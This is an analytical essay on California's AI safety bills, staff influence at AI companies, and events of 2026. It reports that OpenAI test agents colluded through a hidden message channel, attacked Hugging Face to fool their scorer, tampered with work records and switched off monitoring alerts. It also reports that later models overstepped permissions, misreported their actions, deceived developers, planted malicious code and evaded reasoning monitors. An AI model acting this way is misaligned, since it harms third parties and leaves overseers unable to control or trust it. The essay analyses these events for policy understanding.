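Anthropic could replace its promise to pause because no law required the company to keep it. In 2024 California's legislature tried to write such a law, Senate Bill 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. Hardly anyone had drafted rules for AI catastrophes before, so many of those who knew what such rules could sensibly require worked for the companies that would have to follow them. Some of them campaigned for the bill, while others worked to weaken it.

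### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to publish a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. Developers would also have had to undergo an outside audit every year from 2026 and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

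If a violation harmed the public or put it in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

The bill also protected staff who told the state about a dangerous model, even if their employer had broken no law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said she had helped add this protection because insiders felt muzzled by non-disclosure agreements, according to The Markup (2024). Journalists had exposed OpenAI's exit agreements three months earlier, so the former employees who refused to keep quiet probably helped bring about the protection.

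### How the companies responded

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should regulate AI because dangers such as biological weapons are matters of national security. He also warned that engineers would leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener's description is nearly fair, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans but hardly discussed what the plans would contain. Google and Meta also sent Wiener their concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make the state unfavourable to AI development, according to ThePrint.

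Anthropic instead sought changes to the bill. In a July letter signed by its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if legislators made a long list of amendments. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe, so a state agency might well enforce the wrong methods. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans, and courts to consider the quality of a company's plan if a catastrophe happened.

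Legislators accepted roughly half of this. They dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. They also required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid catastrophe, rather than give "reasonable assurance" as in the earlier version. In a second letter, signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". Anthropic added that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign the bill.

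Anthropic's argument about a young field was reasonable, and its edits might have made the bill easier to pass. Its position on whistleblowers is harder to defend. Dempsey had asked legislators to exclude contractors because the draft seemed to cover even food vendors. The final bill counted contractors and advisers as employees only if they worked on the risk of critical harm, which largely resolved that concern. Amodei still called the protections "overly expansive" in his letter.

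Dempsey's work shows that policy staff can have a lot of influence before the first rules are written. But he used that influence on behalf of his employer, Anthropic, so it was not leverage over the company.

### Staff who supported the bill

Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo, answered Kwon the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They wrote that they had joined the company to make its systems safe and left because they no longer trusted it to do so. They pointed out that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, so a company couldn't escape it by moving elsewhere. They also said that OpenAI had already volunteered to do most of what the bill required. If so, the bill's main burden on OpenAI was that others could enforce those commitments. They preferred Anthropic's approach, though they disagreed with some of the changes it had requested.

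On 9 September, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton signed it. The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards. This testimony was useful because legislators can't easily judge a lobbyist's claim that a rule is unworkable.

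The support of 120 current and former employees of four AI companies for SB 1047 did not change OpenAI's position. They made no threat, whereas ten months earlier, 747 employees at OpenAI alone had threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned.

### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the rules should depend on how people use a model, because the bill would apply the same strict standards to a large model doing something trivial as to one making critical decisions. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

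The objection about size can't have been decisive by itself, because a year later Newsom signed a law that also applies only to large models and puts most of its duties on companies with large revenues. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a commentary written after the veto, agrees with Newsom that regulators should look at how people use models, but suggests that "messy political reasons" mattered more. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, had publicly opposed the bill.

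Newsom followed up on his request for evidence by commissioning a group of experts. The group reported in June 2025 and used the tobacco industry's history to argue for making AI companies disclose their internal research on risk.

### A weaker second bill

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch". The bill resembles Anthropic's July 2024 letter in several ways.

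| | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety plan | Up to the company | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Up to the company |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers protected | Direct employees | Employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on risk | Employees who work on risk |
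| Liability after a catastrophe | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | Depends partly on the quality of the plan | No special rule |

Anthropic was not solely responsible for this. The expert group had also recommended transparency, and legislators made many late cuts to satisfy the bill's opponents. They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the law does not protect outside experts a company hires to test or audit its models.

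Anthropic was the only frontier AI company registered in support of the bill. Other supporters included labour unions, AI safety groups and the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored it. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition would increasingly tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. Several business associations opposed the bill or demanded further changes.

Yet SB 53 lacks a part of the 2024 proposal that Anthropic had called essential. Amodei had warned Newsom that if the state required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. Under SB 53 the state can fine a company for breaking its plan, but not for writing a weak one. A company can also change its plan at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote its promise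 to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

The law still lets safety staff report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general and bars their employer from punishing them for it, a protection Jeffrey Wigand lacked at Brown & Williamson. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it, each month, what they have done about the complaint. Staff who successfully sue over a violation of these protections can recover their legal fees.

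Employees whose jobs do not involve managing risk get less from the new protections. But California already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large company to break its own safety plan, so an ordinary engineer who tells the state that her company has broken its plan is probably protected too. Neither protection helps her much if she thinks the plan itself is too weak, or if she goes to a newspaper.

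### The first year in force

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman had said it was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required extra safeguards at that level to guard against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

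Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said this model couldn't, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

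The dispute shows that a law may pose little risk to a company if it lets the company write its own rules, because the company can write them vaguely and interpret them later. OpenAI's safety experts may have been right about the model, but their opinion also became part of the company's legal defence.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company that July exposed a larger gap. It did not trigger any of the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI reported it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under SB 53, a company that loses control of a model generally has to report this only if somebody dies or is injured. Legislators had narrowed the definition of a reportable incident during the final cuts. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this clearly raised the risk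 of critical harm. Under that bill, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in within 72 hours.

Outsiders can't yet tell how many employees have used the whistleblower protections. The attorney general's first anonymised summary of their reports is not due until January 2027.

### Criticism from serving staff

Some employees have criticised their companies in public without resigning. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, revealed that while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. The company had issued the subpoena as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk and sent others to groups including the Midas Project.

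Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X that he might be risking his whole career, but "this doesn't seem great". He added that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Kwon defended the subpoenas, saying that Encode had sided with Musk in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Achiam kept his job, and in February 2026 OpenAI broke up his small team and made him its chief futurist. The company described the change as a routine reorganisation.

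No public evidence shows that OpenAI was punishing Achiam. His freedom to criticise his employer's lawyers matters, given that Philip Morris would not let Victor DeNoble publish a paper about rats. But OpenAI went on defending what Achiam had criticised, so the episode is better evidence that the company tolerated criticism than that employees could influence its decisions.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 employees of the two companies signed an open letter that same February backing Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that the number of signatories later approached a thousand. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to seek the limits it announced in its own agreement, but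 OpenAI also had to worry about its customers and looking worse than Anthropic. By July 2026, more than a thousand people in the industry were asking the government for a way to slow the AI race.

### Money in elections

Companies and their executives can also try to influence who writes the rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored that state's AI safety bill. Meta set up its own political groups, including one for California.

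Public First Action, to which Anthropic gave $20 million, was on the other side. Anthropic's staff could therefore see their employer spending money to support regulation that would bind it. An OpenAI researcher who wanted the New York bill to pass worked for a company whose president, Brockman, was using his own money to help fund a campaign against the bill's author.

The side with more money did not obviously achieve more. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the publication Transformer judged that the industry's groups had done poorly in the midterm elections and that the pro-safety groups had done well.

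### Why a company may welcome rules

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their security throughout development. A week later Public Citizen accused the industry of hypocrisy, Common Dreams reported. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, made a similar complaint in the *Guardian*, noting that some companies now asking for regulation had recently tried to overturn most state AI laws.

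The charge fits OpenAI's record well. It fits Anthropic's less well, because the company supported SB 53 and opposed a ban on state rules, though it had also asked for weaker state rules. It doesn't fit the OpenAI employees who backed SB 1047 against their employer's wishes.

OpenAI may simply have learned from the break-in. But Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that tougher rules could also form a "moat" against smaller competitors. If monitoring cost every developer $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $500 million. OpenAI made the same point in 2025 when arguing for fewer rules, writing that large firms can absorb such costs and "early-stage teams often cannot". For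 now the advantage to large firms would be fairly small, since most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

The tobacco industry provides a precedent for a company supporting its own regulation. In 2009 Philip Morris backed the law that gave the FDA authority over cigarettes. Its main competitors opposed the law and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris sold about half of America's cigarettes, and the law's limits on advertising and new products would make it harder for competitors to catch up. Congress also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero, so the company could accept regulation without risking its main business.

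But the law that protected Philip Morris also requires cigarette companies to give the FDA their research on health effects, which would include experiments like DeNoble's. The FDA later used the same law to order Juul's products off the market. A company's support for a law is therefore poor evidence that the law is useless, though it is a good reason to check what legislators left out.

Safety staff also have their own reason to want rules that bind every company. If the law requires competitors to take the same precautions, managers can no longer refuse a delay by pointing to a less careful rival. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a rule that imposed similar burdens on its rivals would make it easier for its staff to keep those safeguards.

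### The rules arriving in 2027

New York's RAISE Act, the law Bores sponsored, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, as SB 1047 would have required. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), down from $10 million in the version the state legislature passed in 2025.

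An Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53. OpenAI backed both the New York and Illinois laws, according to The Next Web.

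The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. Under an accord signed with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

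Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have had safety teams for years, so the promise to form one adds little there unless the new standards give the team authority. Auditors could add more if they can read internal records and speak privately to staff. The companies can legally abandon the accord, but the state laws will bind them until a legislature or court intervenes. Congress could still replace all three with a weaker national law, and the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI.

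## OpenAI's break-in, the staff letter and the cancelled model of 2026

Staff who warn about AI usually have to argue from forecasts, and Exxon's early warnings show how easily managers can set a forecast aside. In July 2026 one of the feared harms happened when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to.

Over the next five months OpenAI paused some of its work, cancelled a model and proposed limits on the whole industry. Safety staff had wanted such measures for years, but it is hard to tell whether OpenAI acted because of their influence or because the break-in had alarmed more powerful people.

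### How the agents broke in

On 8 July OpenAI began an experiment to measure how well several of its models, including an unreleased one, could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) and meant to keep them isolated.

OpenAI had mistakenly given some of the agents impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that these agents looked for ways to cheat, and that some discovered a place where they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used it, sending more than 70,000 messages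 and files in less than a week.

The agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer that would grade them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about the scorer. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. In their reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway, mostly to help the group.

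The direct damage was small, but hundreds of agents had organised an attack to get a better score, and nobody at OpenAI had wanted it to happen. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

Outsiders learned about all this quickly. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, then let the three investigators work at its offices for six days and gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, whereas Victor DeNoble's nicotine paper took 23 years to be published. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation. It could remove confidential information, but the investigators said they had noted anything important that it removed. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after hearing its comments.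 They did not examine how OpenAI planned to prevent another attack.

### California's lawsuit

The break-in, unlike a forecast, could lead to a lawsuit. On 16 November Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

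The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the public shares. Mississippi also made a public nuisance claim when it sued the cigarette companies in 1994. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

The most serious allegation against OpenAI, as a company with a safety mission, is that it did not tell the public about most of the times it lost control of agents during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that this had happened more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The allegation emerged only through a state investigation. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have counted differently in public. Still, this allegation is closer than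 anything else in OpenAI's record to the old charge that tobacco companies hid what they knew.

The civil penalties are small by comparison, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court found one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for each consumer misled, as California courts can. But a binding order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to safety staff than any fine.

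Bonta's complaint also uses two of OpenAI's own disclosures against it, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In October the company reported that agents working inside it could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

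Safety researchers want to publish such findings, but the company's lawyers can now argue against publishing because a lawsuit has quoted the findings. A court could encourage openness by treating hidden incidents much more harshly than disclosed ones.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, the independent investigation and the company's stronger safeguards. His complaint about whom California chose to sue is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the gap between 80 incidents and 27.

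Because of the lawsuit, a researcher who wants better isolation for a test can now argue that the next escape might cost the company in court. But managers worried about liability may listen to their lawyers more than to her, and the lawyers may simply want her to write less down.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and the number soon reached 1,171.

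The signatories wrote that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They thought that the world might need "the option to buy time", but that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. So they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

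Before this could lead to a slowdown, the government would have to agree, somebody would have to build the tools, and somebody else would have to decide to use them. The signatories asked nothing of their own employers and, as Stan notes, were not asking anyone to pause now.

The letter was arguably a form of pressure from staff. Remmelt had wanted safety-minded people to act together but had no way to organise them. Here more than a thousand acted together, across companies that compete fiercely. Some went further in their personal comments than the shared text did. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people had to coordinate to survive it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to begin designing ways to slow down voluntarily, even before the government got involved. For staff at Meta, signing also meant disagreeing a little with Mark Zuckerberg,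 who had dismissed warnings of human extinction.

The case for calling the letter a company position is stronger. Dario Amodei signed it, as did four people listed as co-founders of Anthropic, including Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic then officially endorsed it. An engineer at Anthropic risked very little by signing a letter her chief executive had signed, and might have found it more awkward to refuse.

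The request also fits Anthropic's decision in February to replace its promise to pause with one that depends mostly on what competitors do. The signatories didn't ask the companies to give anything up, so the letter isn't evidence that staff have leverage over the companies.

One can be too cynical about this. If the main problem is that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, the government is the right body to ask. Companies also have a legal reason to ask it, because American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, whereas an agreement among themselves to hold back their products might be illegal.

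The statement probably had little to do with the break-in, which the signatories did not mention. They were worried about AI that speeds up AI research rather than about agents attacking other companies. But a researcher at OpenAI can now quote the statement to remind her managers that their own chief scientist thinks the world may need more time. Her managers can also quote it, because it acknowledges that companies are under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

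### OpenAI slows down alone

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models. Sam Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Alignment is the work of getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI's announcement, that its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

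The accident appears to have slowed OpenAI more than Anthropic's mission slowed Anthropic. Anyone who had chosen an employer by its reputation for safety would have expected Anthropic to slow down more. But Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, and OpenAI had just had the worse accident.

The pause ended, and by late September OpenAI had released Astra as GPT-6 Astra and was preparing an improved version.

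### The model OpenAI cancelled

That version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report.

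Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. The model was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

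Either fault would be annoying by itself, but together they are dangerous because an owner can't correct an agent that oversteps and then hides what it did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown a similar combination in July. Many of them aimed to tamper with the records of their own work, although only to fool the automated scorer.

Abandoning a planned release because safety staff objected is some of the best evidence a company can give that it yields to them. Researchers found the problem, a safety official explained it in public, and OpenAI cancelled a launch the day before its annual developer conference. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected some people to call the cancellation a stunt to make the model sound powerful. He doubted this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models and some users were promising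 to switch to Anthropic.

A better reason for doubt is that OpenAI was in legal trouble. Bonta's office announced its investigation that same month and served the company with a subpoena on 30 September, two days after the cancellation. If OpenAI had released a model it knew to be more deceptive and the model had then attacked somebody, the state's lawyers would have asked for the test results first. That risk might have led managers to cancel the model even if they cared nothing for their safety staff.

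But those managers would have needed the staff to run the tests. Real harm seems most likely to have changed the balance at OpenAI by making it much riskier to ignore what the researchers found. They were probably no more willing to resign in September than in June.

Cancelling a release also protects only the people who would have used the product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal OpenAI test, and one of the models behind them had never been for sale. Jain said the company wanted its development to be safe internally as well as for users. Yet OpenAI planned to keep building on the same underlying model, and outsiders had to trust it to prevent another escape.

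### Whether a private company should decide

Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. A company earns more by having the best model on the market, and rivals might rush to exploit any delay. He also had reason to distrust OpenAI in particular, because the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data.

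He wanted governments to assess each new model and decide whether it is safe enough to release. A reader replied that only OpenAI could decide not to release a model, because OpenAI had created it. California law works roughly this way today, since SB 53 does not let the state veto a model. E-cigarettes are regulated differently, and Juul had to persuade the FDA to allow its products on the market.

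One problem with government approval is that officials would need people who understand these models, and most of those people work for the companies. On the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, however, the British government's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, the model had invented identities to deceive software developers and slipped malicious code into their projects. It often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. A government body can evidently discover such behaviour, but the institute had no power to act on what it found.

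Safety staff might lose some influence to a regulator, because their judgement would no longer be final, but they would gain an ally whom their managers couldn't overrule. As things stand, OpenAI could have reversed Jain's decision the following week without asking anyone outside the company.

### What the cancellation cost

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after California sued. The cancelled model had been due in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a new flagship. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime, and OpenAI lost only whatever extra business a better model would have brought.

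The replacement beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work and cost less than a third as much to run, and OpenAI cut the basic prices by 20%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). So an AI company can drop a flagship model over safety and release a better one about seven weeks later, which weakens any manager's claim that the smallest delay would be fatal.

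Outside testers had access to the new model by 26 October, four weeks after the cancellation. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, describes testing an early version with one layer of protection switched off. The model rarely refused a set of dangerous requests that earlier models had refused more often. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. The change was useful and probably cheap, and it added a second line of defence, since versions with the full safeguards had refused the requests throughout.

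The alignment results were less impressive. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests progress on the first of the faults that had led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

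The cancelled model's other fault was that it failed to report accurately. If GPT-6.1 Astra was far worse at this than GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI held both models to the same standard. If it was only slightly worse, OpenAI may have relaxed the standard after several weeks without a new flagship. It may also have judged that omissions are tolerable in a model that mostly stays within its instructions. Telling these explanations apart would require both models' scores on the same tests.

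GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that a model that can spot a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He praises OpenAI for admitting that this was its first public release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework. Many safety researchers would have wanted to delay the release.

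On this evidence, OpenAI's safety staff had some leverage in the autumn of 2026. They could stop a model that was measurably worse than the last one, but nothing suggests that they could have stopped a more capable model that was no better.

### Proposals to limit the whole industry

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). In 2017, when Page Hedley suggested a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race, Brockman kept asking how it would help OpenAI win.

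The proposal depends on measuring how capable a model is. Pachocki suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the labs could agree not to go below a set figure until they had met certain conditions.

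Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For instance, a lab could deliberately make its model worse at predicting the text that everyone had agreed to use.

He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. A lab that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model.

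Computing power, the measure legislators have preferred, also has problems. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 1047 would have covered only models above that threshold. Governor Newsom's complaint that the bill might miss dangerous models looks stronger now than when he made it.

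In July, Schulman hoped the labs would start designing such mechanisms themselves, and by December two had begun. This is progress, though the proposals have not yet made either company give anything up. OpenAI suggested a limit that doesn't apply until others accept it, and Anthropic explained why the measure wouldn't work. Both a sincere company and one that wanted to prolong the discussion would do these things. Safety staff could find out which kind of company they work for by asking their managers to name a figure.

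### The lawsuit against slowing down

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer their customers less. If four car makers promised one another not to improve their engines, drivers would have a good case. But the subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements are usually not enough. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic publicly declined to slow down, which makes an agreement harder to prove.

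The suit could still discourage cooperation. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

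They have some reason to be careful, since cooperation among the cigarette companies may have helped keep Liggett's safer cigarette off the market. But without clear guidance, a manager who doesn't want a joint delay can use the law as an excuse, telling her safety team that she agrees with them but the lawyers won't let her contact competitors.

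## The resignations of autumn 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how the whole industry might slow down, three of their employees left and publicly explained why. Joe Benton and David Robinson had worked on safety, while Jacob Coxon, who attracted by far the most attention, had worked on making models more capable.

| | Jacob Coxon | Joe Benton | David Robinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Trained models at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Safety researcher at Anthropic | Led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports |
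| Published his reasons | 8 September | 11 September | 3 October |
| Main complaint | Both companies are racing to build superintelligence | Competition makes companies neglect safety, and outsiders can't see it happening | OpenAI relies on trial and error |
| What he did next | Left the AI industry | Took a job at the evaluator METR | Took his case to the press |

### Jacob Coxon and the race

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a company trains a model on huge amounts of text before teaching it how to behave. He announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed how much was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He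 called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take on everyone's behalf.

He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he did not say it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower, but he didn't reveal any misconduct. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors. But he expected it would eventually have to "skip steps in the oversight process". Jeffrey Wigand, by contrast, could name a chemical that Brown & Williamson had refused to remove from its tobacco. Anthropic's managers could agree with nearly everything Coxon wrote without admitting they had done anything wrong.

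Coxon's one accusation about the present was that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. Outsiders can't check what anyone said to him privately. The accusation resembles the old charge against the tobacco companies, but the gap between public statements and private beliefs is much smaller. Cigarette executives publicly denied a danger that their own scientists recognised, while the people Coxon describes admit the danger but sound calmer about it than they feel.

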